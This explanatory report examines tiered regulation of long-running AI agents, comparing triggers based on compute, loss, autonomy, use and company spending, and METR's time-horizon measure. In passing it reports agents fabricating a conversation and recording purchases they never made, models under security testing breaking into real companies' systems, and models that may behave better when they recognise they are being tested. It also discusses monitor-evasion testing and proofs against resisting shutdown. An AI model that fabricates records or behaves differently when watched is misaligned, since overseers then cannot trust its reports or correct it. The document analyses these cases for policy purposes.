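# Regulating AI agents that act autonomously for long periods: when lighter rules should give way to stricter ones

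## Long-running AI agents and tiered regulation

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions, usually through tools, with limited human supervision. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent built on the same model can search the web, write to strangers, run programs and spend money, and it can keep working for hours or days. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on the subject, regulates AI in tiers, with few duties for systems that look harmless and many for systems that look dangerous. An agent can start in the light tier and later become dangerous enough to need stricter rules.

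Researchers and companies disagree about what counts as an "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and quotes two leading developers who still differ. OpenAI's definition requires that a system can "independently accomplish tasks" for someone, while Anthropic's requires that the model direct its own process and tool use. The difference would matter to a lawyer, because a program that works through a fixed script written by an engineer might satisfy OpenAI's wording but fails Anthropic's, since the script determines what happens next. The definition given above follows Anthropic's in requiring the system to choose its actions.

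### How an agent works

A present-day agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email on its own, so the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A tool is anything outside the model that it can operate, such as a web browser, a code interpreter, an email account or a payment service. On each pass, the scaffold gives the model the goal and the situation so far, and the model writes the next action. The scaffold then carries out that action with the right tool and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next pass.

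Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial version of this design. The loop calls every tool in the same way, by sending a name and an input, and gets text back. This works whether the name refers to a test program or a bank account, so a customer can give an agent a new power without changing the model. Memory is harder to handle because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks outgrow it. The scaffold then has to summarise or drop some of the history, and nobody can be sure in advance which details a later step will need.

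In a hypothetical case, a small company that sews bicycle bags asks an agent to find a supplier of 2,000 brass buckles and order them for no more than $3,000. On Monday the agent searches the web, reads about forty pages, saves a shortlist of six suppliers in its notes and emails each of them for a quote. Then it pauses until the scaffold restarts it with a reply. On Tuesday four replies arrive. One supplier sells only in lots of 10,000. Another quotes in euros, so the agent converts the price. It also asks about delivery and writes a comparison in its notes. On Wednesday it picks a supplier, fills in the order form, pays with the company's card and files the invoice. The task takes perhaps a hundred actions.

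The owner could step in on Monday to approve the shortlist before any email leaves the company, on Tuesday to choose among the quotations, or on Wednesday to confirm the payment. The owner could also watch the log and interrupt when something looks odd, or switch on automatic approval and hear about the purchase when the buckles arrive. The model is the same in all these arrangements. A poor web search does no harm, but a payment may be hard to get back, so a single approval just before the payment gives most of the protection that a hundred approvals would.

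An owner's approval of a payment does not catch every error. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent records one supplier's delivery time as five days when the email said five weeks. Its choice on Wednesday follows correctly from its notes, and an owner who approves the payment based on the agent's own summary will see nothing wrong.

### Ability, running time, permission and breadth

The term "highly autonomous" can mean any of four things when applied to an agent, and a regulator who doesn't distinguish between them will measure the wrong one.

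The evaluation group METR measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish by how long they would take a person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours for a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that these are the hours a person would need. The model may take far less time.

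The time an agent spends working without interruption varies widely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch was about 45 seconds, and only the longest one in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes in early January 2026. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) left OpenAI's programming agent working for about 25 hours to build a design tool from scratch. Run time is an unreliable measure of how much work an agent does, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner and several agents can share a job. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's heaviest internal users generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day by running many agents in parallel. The same study found that 25.6% of sampled individual users had requested at least one piece of work that would take a person over eight hours. Another model estimated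 those hours, and the figure counts requests, so it is better evidence of what people want agents to do than of what agents complete.

Here, autonomy means how far a system acts without a person approving or correcting its steps. It depends on the permission people give as well as the system's ability, which is why Anthropic treats it as a feature of a deployment, produced jointly by the model, the user and the product. Claude Code, for example, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that new users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The company's data also suggest that people give agents less latitude than the models could handle. If so, autonomy can rise considerably without a new model.

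The last of the four is breadth. A company builds or sells a narrow system for one limited kind of task, while a general-purpose model can do many kinds and go into many products. An agent could be both very autonomous and very narrow, such as one that only trades a single currency. Most agents are broader than that. Kolt (2025), in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents*, reported that 75% of the 67 agents in an early public index either operated computers for diverse tasks or helped to write software.

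### Why length matters for risk

Part of the answer is arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, if the steps are independent and if any failure spoils the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

*P* = *r*ⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time. The first agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has an even chance at about 693. A seemingly modest gain in reliability therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, and regulators can easily miss how much has changed.

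The formula underestimates reliability when agents can repair their own mistakes. Choi had the programming agent test its work at every milestone and fix any failure before going on. If such checks catch and fix nine errors in ten, an agent with 99% reliability per step performs like one with 99.9%. This approach suits software because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but an order for café supplies has no such test. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an AI manager that ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and then 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The formula can also overestimate reliability, since errors are often not independent. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not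 bought them. Those records caused errors in every later step that relied on them.

People also check less of an agent's work as tasks become more complex. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks sent through its public interface and 67% on complex ones, and it regards both figures as upper bounds. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions than new users but interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and intervening, rather than simply neglecting oversight. It is still unclear whether watching works as well outside programming, where it can take an expert to spot a bad result.

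What an agent's actions affect also matters. A chatbot's false statement does harm when a reader believes it, but an agent can directly alter someone else's system. In 2026, models under security testing broke into the systems of real companies. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample to be irreversible, but in a sample of almost a million, that is about 8,000 calls.

An agent that can work unattended for long periods also removes a criminal's need to hire and trust accomplices. Fraud and intrusion have always taken patient work, such as finding targets, writing to them, and following up for weeks. Kolt lists autonomous cyberattacks and online fraud among the risks specific to agents.

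### An office shop

The best-documented small example of a long-running agent is from 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the model could search the web, keep notes in a file, use a simulated email account, chat with customers and set prices. Andon Labs staff did the physical work and played the wholesaler.

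The agent found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, for a time told customers to pay into a nonexistent account, and let customers talk it into discounts. It planned to end the discounts but brought them back within days. At the end of March, it made up a conversation with a nonexistent employee, then told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not determine what triggered this.

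The second phase went much better. A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), credits newer models, software for tracking customers and stock, and above all a set procedure that made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped little, perhaps because it ran on the same model as the first agent and shared its blind spots. The system still had weaknesses. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 United States law forbids it. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried the system in their newsroom, it gave away a games console and, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lost more than $1,000.

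For a regulator, how the agent improved matters more than the trivial sums involved. Anthropic got a noticeably more capable shopkeeper by using general-purpose models and changing the scaffold and instructions, without training a model specifically to run a shop. The agent had no means of payment and had to ask a person before buying anything. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since given another agent $100,000, a corporate card and a San Francisco shop to fill, and that this agent hired the staff. In August 2026, little more than a year after the snack-selling experiment, it recommended dismissing one of them. Andon Labs had prompted it to look up an attendance policy that it had written months earlier and lost track of. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

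### Tiers, triggers and escalation

Tiered regulation sorts systems, models or companies into groups with different duties. The lighter tier is the set of rules, possibly none, that applies to a system by default. Escalation is the move to stricter duties, and a trigger is the fact that starts it, such as a test result, a reported incident or the amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model). If a trigger depends on a measured quantity, the threshold is the level at which the trigger is met.

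An agent can fall in the lighter tier because its provider, the organisation that develops it or places it on the market, sold it for a narrow purpose, trained it with modest computing power, or released it before anyone knew what it could do. The first reason matters under the AI Act, which sorts systems largely by intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that agents strain this assumption. They find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not automatically as high-risk ones, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems.

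One option is to put every agent under strict rules from the start. Mitchell and colleagues go further in a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy. The argument against strict rules for all agents is that most of what they do is routine. By Anthropic's figures, a law requiring human approval of every action would have people approve about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one, and people who approve things all day stop reading them. Anthropic opposes such a mandate and wants rules to focus on whether someone is in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic is not neutral, since it sells agents, and its data cover only its own customers. But the objection to blanket approval does not depend on its figures being exact.

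The opposite approach is to classify a system once, at release, and leave it in that tier. This takes little work and is predictable, but it fails in the cases that matter most. The shop agent improved through new tools and procedures, and experienced users of Claude Code widened its permissions by changing a setting. Neither change involved a release that a regulator would notice. A lack of information makes the problem worse. When Kolt and others compiled their index, fewer than 10% of developers reported any external safety evaluation. If a lighter tier requires little reporting, regulators may never get the facts that would justify moving a system out of it.

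Escalation tries to combine the benefits of lighter and stricter rules, and it needs many parts to work. Someone has to choose what to measure, set a threshold, and run tests that show what an agent can really do. Because tools, permissions and purposes change after release, the regime also needs a rule about which changes count, as well as incident reports and monitoring data from providers and from deployers, the organisations that use the agents. It needs a legal power to reclassify a system already on the market, and stricter duties that would actually reduce the risk. It also needs a body to make decisions, a standard of evidence for them, a deadline, and a way to return a system to the lighter rules if the trigger was a false alarm.

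## What a trigger should measure: compute, ability, autonomy or use

Before setting a threshold, a regulator has to decide what to measure. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the model's abilities, how far an agent acts alone, what people use it for, and the size of the company behind it. These measures differ in who has the information. A developer knows how much compute it used for training, but perhaps only the customer knows that an agent has been sending emails unsupervised for days.

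### Training compute

Lawmakers chose training compute because it is a single number that a developer knows before training starts, and because for years it predicted ability fairly well. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model is highly capable above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York define frontier models by a line at 10²⁶. Outsiders can often estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

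*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) applies the rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is about 4 × 10²⁵, four times the European figure and less than half of the Californian one.

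Osogami, a researcher at IBM, explains that a compute threshold assumes that if models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP have proved very safe, models trained with 10²⁵ are probably safe enough, whatever else differs about their training. This is reasonable for language models of similar design, but it fits agents poorly because much of an agent's ability can come from the computing it does after training. For example, an agent can try twenty plans, test each one and keep the best, and a measure of training compute counts none of this.

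Regulators could also count this later computing (inference compute), but Osogami doubts that it would help. An agent can save the results of one run and use them in the next, so nobody can say where a run ends. Several people can run copies of the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other. An agent can also fine-tune its model on a plan that took hours to find, and afterwards produce the same plan in a single step that takes little compute.

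Better algorithms weaken the compute threshold even more. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles an index of model ability, likewise says that better software lets developers reach a given ability with less compute.

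*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, so it doesn't omit a large block of compute from that stage. But a reply to the post points out that the word "most" in the disclosure doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

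Anthropic wants to lower the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the higher threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would raise costs for small developers and help well-funded laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models are at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is much smaller, at least for Anthropic. McCandlish expects the change to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently.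 That doesn't really address Sacks's concern about which developers can afford to comply.

A lower compute threshold also becomes outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress. Meanwhile, the lower threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model much weaker than the models behind current agents.

### Loss and general ability

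A regulator could instead measure something closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss is the average penalty for poor predictions on text it has not seen:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so people also call the loss log-perplexity. Loss is attractive because it puts broad ability into one number, it does not top out as exams do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might also provide warning of abilities nobody has thought to test.

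Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor their models better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's strongest disclosed internal model stood at 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times the earlier pace. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two or three months.

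Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a bad basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had practically the same loss, 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

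Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer can make it look worse by changing how training winds down, with little effect on the finished product, whereas making the product score worse on useful tasks would lose sales. A more basic problem, Davidmanheim adds, is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so a single limit on loss would treat the two companies differently.

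Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. Anthropic ran automated audits on four models that went through the later stages of training together. The models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is preliminary, and the largest model also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

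Kaplan proposes combining several measures. Developers would keep loss as an early warning, add an index of general ability measured after all training, test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research and how often people remain involved. Independent evaluators working inside the companies, with access to unreleased models, would check the results. Companies might also wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research. Outsiders have almost none of this information. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for its best public one, and a regulator watching only releases would not have seen the stronger model.

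Kaplan and Pachocki are arguing about how to pace frontier development, and a regulator of agents can use only part of the bundle. An index score applies to a model, so two agents built on the same model have the same score even if one can only read a calendar and the other has a bank account. Even the model's own abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty for abilities relevant to AI research.

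### Counting strong properties

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from technology, would make autonomy part of the trigger. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. It also proposes a separate cap on compute.

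| Tier | Trigger | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Authorities approve a company's assessment that bounds the risk of major harm |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specification, including control and a permanent kill-switch |
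| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second when running | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without "significant human oversight or intervention". The institute includes autonomous vehicles and financial trading bots in this category, but not GPT-4 or image classifiers. Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks the system was not specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general.

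A laboratory could test all three, but only after somebody replaced "many", "complex" and "significant" with numbers, and the results would depend on the numbers chosen. The examples help more with typical cases than with borderline ones. A trading bot that follows two fixed rules takes real-world actions all day without supervision, so it counts as having strong autonomy. GPT-4 does not, which is fair for a chatbot, but in 2023 hobbyists were already running GPT-4 in a loop with a web browser. Changing the scaffold in this way would move the same model up a category. A tester would therefore have to examine the whole agent, including its tools and permissions, and could not certify the model alone.

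The requirements rise sharply when a system has three properties instead of two. The institute places o3 in RT2 because it is general and intelligent. Give a model like that tools and a long unsupervised task, and it arguably reaches RT3, where its provider must prove mathematically that it will never resist being turned off. No one knows how to produce such a proof for a large language model. The institute suggests that AI could write verifiable programs to replace neural networks whose workings nobody can check. Until that works, RT3 would in practice ban most capable general agents. That should appeal to people who want such a ban, but it means that any decision about where "strong" begins is also a decision about what to prohibit.

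According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were at less than a tenth of the compute cap, so the cap looks like less of a backstop than it did in 2025.

### How long an agent acts alone

Osogami would directly limit how many actions an agent can take without supervision. Designers can leave out dangerous actions, so each remaining action, such as searching the web or sending a file, is harmless by itself in normal circumstances, but long combinations of them can be dangerous. Osogami's simplest rule lets an agent take up to *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. After *T* actions, the agent must stop or continue under a person's careful supervision.

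A developer or deployer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take by itself, the maximum length of a run and the method for measuring it, and evidence that shorter runs have been safe. The authority would then decide whether to allow deployment. Osogami suggests counting only actions with outside effects. The agent that bought brass buckles in the earlier example took perhaps a hundred actions, but only about nine reached anyone else: six requests for quotes, a question about delivery, an order and a payment.

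The attraction is that actions are easy to record. Whoever runs the scaffold has the log, so an inspector need not guess at the state of the world or what happens inside the model. Evidence of safety is harder to get. An agent with 20 possible actions has about ten trillion different sequences of ten, which is too many to test. Sampling isn't enough either, because a tester would need about three million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million goes badly wrong, and Osogami is concerned with catastrophes that could happen only once. In practice a regulator would rely on ordinary experience with shorter runs, which is some evidence but much weaker than the word "all" implies.

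The list of actions is also a problem, because "run a program" counts as one action but covers every program anyone could write. Osogami responds that an agent whose options are too open-ended to check is not ready for deployment. That would exclude programming agents, probably the most widely used kind. Osogami acknowledges other gaps, including how to make agents halt reliably and what to do when separate agents cooperate by chance. For agents that cooperate on purpose, the proposal replaces the sequence with a graph of all the agents' actions, so that a company can't escape a 50-step limit by handing the work to a second agent at step 49.

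### The user's role and autonomy certificates

A count of an agent's actions doesn't measure what the person does between those actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and either can take over. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can watch and press an emergency stop.

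Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice separate from its ability, so a very able agent can work under an operator and a poor one can run with only an observer. They propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The same web agent might be allowed to run under an observer inside a test network but only under an approver on the open internet.

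One proposal is to find an agent's autonomy level by measuring how little user involvement it needs to reach a chosen score on a set of tasks. This test is practical, but it measures competence with little help, and a fraudster's agent might score very well. The certifier would still need to judge separately how much harm the agent could do at each level.

The roles also describe a product's interface better than they describe how people use it. Anthropic's data on Claude Code showed that experienced users turn on automatic approval much more often than new ones. A user who clicks "yes" to everything is in practice an observer, even if the product is designed to make them an approver. The deployer's logs could reveal this, for instance if a person approves 400 requests in a row at two seconds each, but a certifier who sees the agent only before release has no such logs.

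### Measuring agency itself

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) divides agency into preference rigidity (how firmly a system keeps its preferences when someone tries to change them), independent operation and goal persistence. It proposes using representation engineering to find the patterns of activity inside the model that accompany each one, measure their strength, and increase or reduce it. A regulator could then require agency tests, set limits for particular fields such as finance, and impose a ceiling on all systems. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency.

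This would separate agency from intelligence, which most measures combine, and a provider whose model scored too high could adjust the model to lower the score. But it requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but a company renting the model over the internet does not. Researchers would also have to show that a pattern found in short tests still predicts what a model does on the third day of a task. Persistence may also come from the scaffold rather than the model. The buckle agent kept pursuing its goal from Monday to Wednesday because the scaffold saved its notes and restarted it whenever a reply came, so a model with no detectable persistence could have done the same.

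### Use and harm

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject much of the premise. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and think its risks depend mostly on where people use it. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam. The people who run email filters, browsers and banks are better placed to stop the scam, and their defences work whichever model wrote the message. On this view, policy should strengthen such defences and let each industry's existing rules govern how AI is used there.

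An example from stock trading supports their case. In 2012 a faulty automated program at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program was simple by current standards, and no measure of general ability would have flagged it as dangerous. It was dangerous because it was connected directly to the stock market, and financial regulators already have authority over such connections.

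Use-based rules work less well when a product has no settled use. A provider can describe a web agent as an assistant for errands, but each customer decides what it does. The deployer and the customer know how the agent is actually used, and victims know the harm, but the provider may know neither. A trigger based on harm also takes effect only after the harm is done, which is tolerable when an agent makes a bad restaurant booking but much less so when it breaks into a hospital's computers.

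### The company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the strictest duties should attach to large developers as companies, regardless of the characteristics of any one model. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development, with an illustrative threshold of $1 billion. Accountants can verify spending, and start-ups stay out of scope. The duties can also cover things that testing a released model cannot, such as security against theft and the use of unreleased models inside the company.

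Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this argument. Kaplan says compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but developers use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A trigger based on a company's total spending would include these uses, which the count for a single training run misses. It could also give the regulator a right to figures such as those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which include how well people oversee the actions of the company's own agents. Anthropic now publishes these figures voluntarily.

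A trigger based on a developer's spending can miss a small company with a strong agent. The company may have built only the scaffold around a model that someone else spent a billion dollars developing. Even for large developers, the boundary is unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies should be subject to California's law among the choices the state still has to make in implementing it.

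### Two agents under every scheme

Two hypothetical products show how much the choice of measure matters. The first, built by a twelve-person firm, is a trading agent that can only buy and sell euro futures. Its small model took 10²¹ FLOP to train. The agent places up to 4,000 orders a day without approval and does about as well as the firm's best human trader.

The other product is a web agent built by a start-up from a free, downloadable general-purpose model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The start-up connects the model to a browser, an email account, a code interpreter and a prepaid card, and sells the agent for $20 a month. The agent works for up to four days and then sends the customer a summary. It matches experts at some tasks and falls well short at others.

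| Scheme | Trading agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, line at 10²⁵ | Lighter tier | Lighter tier, narrowly |
| Index of general ability | No meaningful score | Depends on the model's score |
| Future of Life Institute | RT2 (autonomy, intelligence) | RT2 (autonomy, generality), or RT3 if testers find expert-level skill across many tasks |
| Osogami | Could earn a long limit | Short limit, or no permission |
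| Feng and colleagues | Observer level, certificate plausible | Observer level by design, certificate probably stops at approver |
| Boddy and Joseph | Method does not readily apply | Measurable, since anyone can download the model |
| Use | Strict financial rules | Depends on each customer |
| Company spending | Lighter tier | Lighter tier |

A training-compute threshold misses the web agent because its model falls just under it. A threshold based on company spending misses it because another organisation paid for the model. A regulator could regulate that organisation instead, but the organisation has no record of what the start-up's customers are doing. The Future of Life Institute's tiers do cover the web agent, but they put it in the same tier as the trading agent because they count a system's properties without distinguishing which ones it has. The trading agent can lose its owner's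 money in a single market, while the web agent can write to strangers, run code and buy things.

Osogami's rule better separates the trading agent from the web agent. The trading agent has a handful of possible actions and millions of past orders as evidence, while the web agent's options are practically unlimited. But a long safe record is weaker evidence if the next market crash is unlike anything in it, so the financial rules should still apply. The use-based approach therefore provides most of the regulation the trading agent needs, but very little for the web agent until a customer does something alarming with it.

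### A filter followed by tests

Testing agents well takes experts, computing time and realistic environments, so a regulator can't test every agent. It can choose which agents to test using facts that a provider could report in an afternoon, then use the test results to decide which agents should face stricter rules. Those facts might include the training compute of the underlying model, its score on a public index, the number of outside actions the agent can take between approvals, and whether the agent can spend money, run code or open accounts.

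Suppose there are 1,000 agents on the market and 20 are dangerous enough to need stricter rules. A filter flags 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980, and the regulator tests the 116 flagged agents. If the tests correctly identify 90% of dangerous agents and misclassify 5% of harmless ones, about 16 dangerous agents and 5 harmless ones move to the stricter tier. Testing all 1,000 would move about 18 dangerous agents and 49 harmless ones. At $50,000 a test, the filter reduces the cost of testing from $50 million to $5.8 million.

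These numbers are made up, but the same problem arises with any filter. Later tests can clear a harmless agent that the filter flagged, but they can't catch a dangerous agent that it passed, because that agent would never be tested. If a filter based only on compute flagged 6 of the 20, testing would miss the other 14. The filter should therefore flag agents readily and use more than one criterion. A high score for the underlying model should be enough to send an agent for testing. A long unsupervised run combined with open-ended tools should also be enough, and this would catch the $20 web agent. The trading agent has long runs but a short list of actions, and the regulator could refer it to the financial authorities without testing it.

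Providers will adjust their products to the questions on the form. If the threshold is 50 outside actions between approvals, some products will request a click after 49, and some users will install a program that clicks for them. A regulator can discourage this by checking a random sample of logs against the forms and by having some randomly chosen agents tested even though the filter did not flag them. These random tests are also the only way to estimate how many dangerous agents the filter misses.

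## Measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete

METR's time horizon measures the tasks an AI agent can complete by the hours a skilled person would need for the same work. Legislators can understand that unit more easily than an index score such as 179, which ranks a model against others but doesn't show what it can do. This makes the time horizon the obvious candidate for a legal threshold on long-running agents. For example, a rule could require a provider to submit an agent for testing once its horizon reaches 40 hours, or one working week.

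### From human hours to a curve

METR first measures how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed paid professionals with about five years' experience on most of them. Picking out a particular type of file from four names takes about three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulation 30 times faster takes about eight hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful human attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of two and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

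An agent then tries the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times each now. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as human time rises, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls each time *t* doubles. When *t* equals *h*, *x* is zero and *p* is 50%.

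An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 1 per doubling succeeds about 88% of the time on a 10-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than its horizon (*x* = 2). It succeeds about 12% of the time on a 160-hour task, which is two doublings longer. For an 80% chance of success, *x* must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the agent's 80% horizon is 40 / 2^1.39, or about 15 hours.

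A slope of 1 overstates the agent's reliability on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the 40-hour agent has an 80% horizon of only 8 hours, but it completes 160-hour tasks 23% of the time. It is less reliable for a day's work than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1, but more likely to complete a month's work. An employer would prefer the agent with the steeper slope, while a regulator worried about a rare but very long intrusion should worry more about the one with the shallower slope.

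Researchers use the logistic curve for convenience, and nobody has shown that agents fail in this way. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compares it with a simpler assumption, that success decays exponentially with human time. This is the formula *P* = *r*ⁿ again, with hours in place of steps. The two methods ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. For a 40-hour horizon, exponential decay predicts 84% success on 10-hour tasks and 6% on 160-hour tasks, close to the logistic figures. The methods differ more at high reliability, where the logistic curve with a slope of 1 gives a 99% horizon of about 100 minutes and exponential decay gives 35.

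METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could make the result unreliable. A regulator who wants to know when an agent becomes almost certain to succeed will need another method.

### Difficulty and running time

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon can't necessarily work unattended for 40 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent that bought brass buckles ran from Monday to Wednesday, but it spent most of that time waiting for replies, and a person could have done the errand in perhaps two hours of work.

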